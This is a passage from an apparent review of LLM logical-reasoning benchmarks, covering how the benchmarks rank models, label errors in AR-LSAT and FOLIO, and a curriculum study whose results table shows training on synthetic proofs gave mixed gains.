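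Rankings on different benchmarks agree better when the models differ more in ability. Among the five older models tested with three demonstrations in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-9B were the top two on both open-world ProofWriter and FOLIO, Llama-3.1-8B was third, and Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B were the bottom two. The benchmarks can therefore distinguish a weak model from a much stronger one, but they don't reliably order models of similar ability.

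A single model's scores can vary widely across logic benchmarks. Ni and colleagues list GPT-4o with chain-of-thought at 99% on PrOntoQA but only 36.1% on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from a US law school entrance exam. GPT-4o scored 65.6% on JustLogic, though that benchmark's shortcuts may have inflated the score.

AR-LSAT has since become easy for the best models. In the same paper, Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, scored 95.65% (220 of 230) with chain-of-thought. Ni and colleagues also found eight wrong labels in the test set and one question that didn't match its puzzle. A perfect solver would therefore score about 96%, and the remaining differences between top models would mostly come from mistakes in the labels. Earlier researchers also found errors in 22 of FOLIO's 204 validation questions, so *Prove What You Can* left them out.

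### Whether training on synthetic proofs helps elsewhere

The curriculum study tested its Qwen3-1.7B models on 14 reasoning benchmarks. The model trained with gradually increasing lookahead beat the one trained without a curriculum on 11 of them, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the order of training problems matters, at least for the one training run of each model. The case for synthetic proofs as such is much weaker:

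| Test | Demonstrations | Base model | No curriculum | Curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter, closed-world | 0 | 52.7% | 55.2% | 67.9% |
| RuleTaker | 5 | 67.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| FOLIO | 8 | 45.3% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| JustLogic | 3 | 60.9% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| ProverQA | 2 | 48.0% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 3 | 25.5% | 48.3% | 53.5% |

On FOLIO, the curriculum model answered one more question correctly than the base model. On JustLogic, it did seven points worse.

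The strangest result is that the curriculum raised accuracy by 15 points on ProofWriter but lowered it by eight on RuleTaker. Closed-world ProofWriter comes from nearly the same generator as RuleTaker, so better deduction should have raised both scores. The main known difference is that the RuleTaker prompt had five demonstrations and the ProofWriter prompt had none. The base model scored 67.8% on RuleTaker with demonstrations, almost the same as the curriculum model's 67.9% on ProofWriter without them. The training may therefore have partly taught things that demonstrations can also teach, such as how to use the labels. Running both models on both benchmarks with zero and five demonstrations would test this.

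Training on general instructions alone gave 53.2% on ZebraLogic, so the large gain there isn't specific to proofs either. Over all 14 benchmarks, the curriculum model averaged 53.0% and the instruction-only model 51.8%. Without the two ProofWriter sets, both averaged 51.6%.
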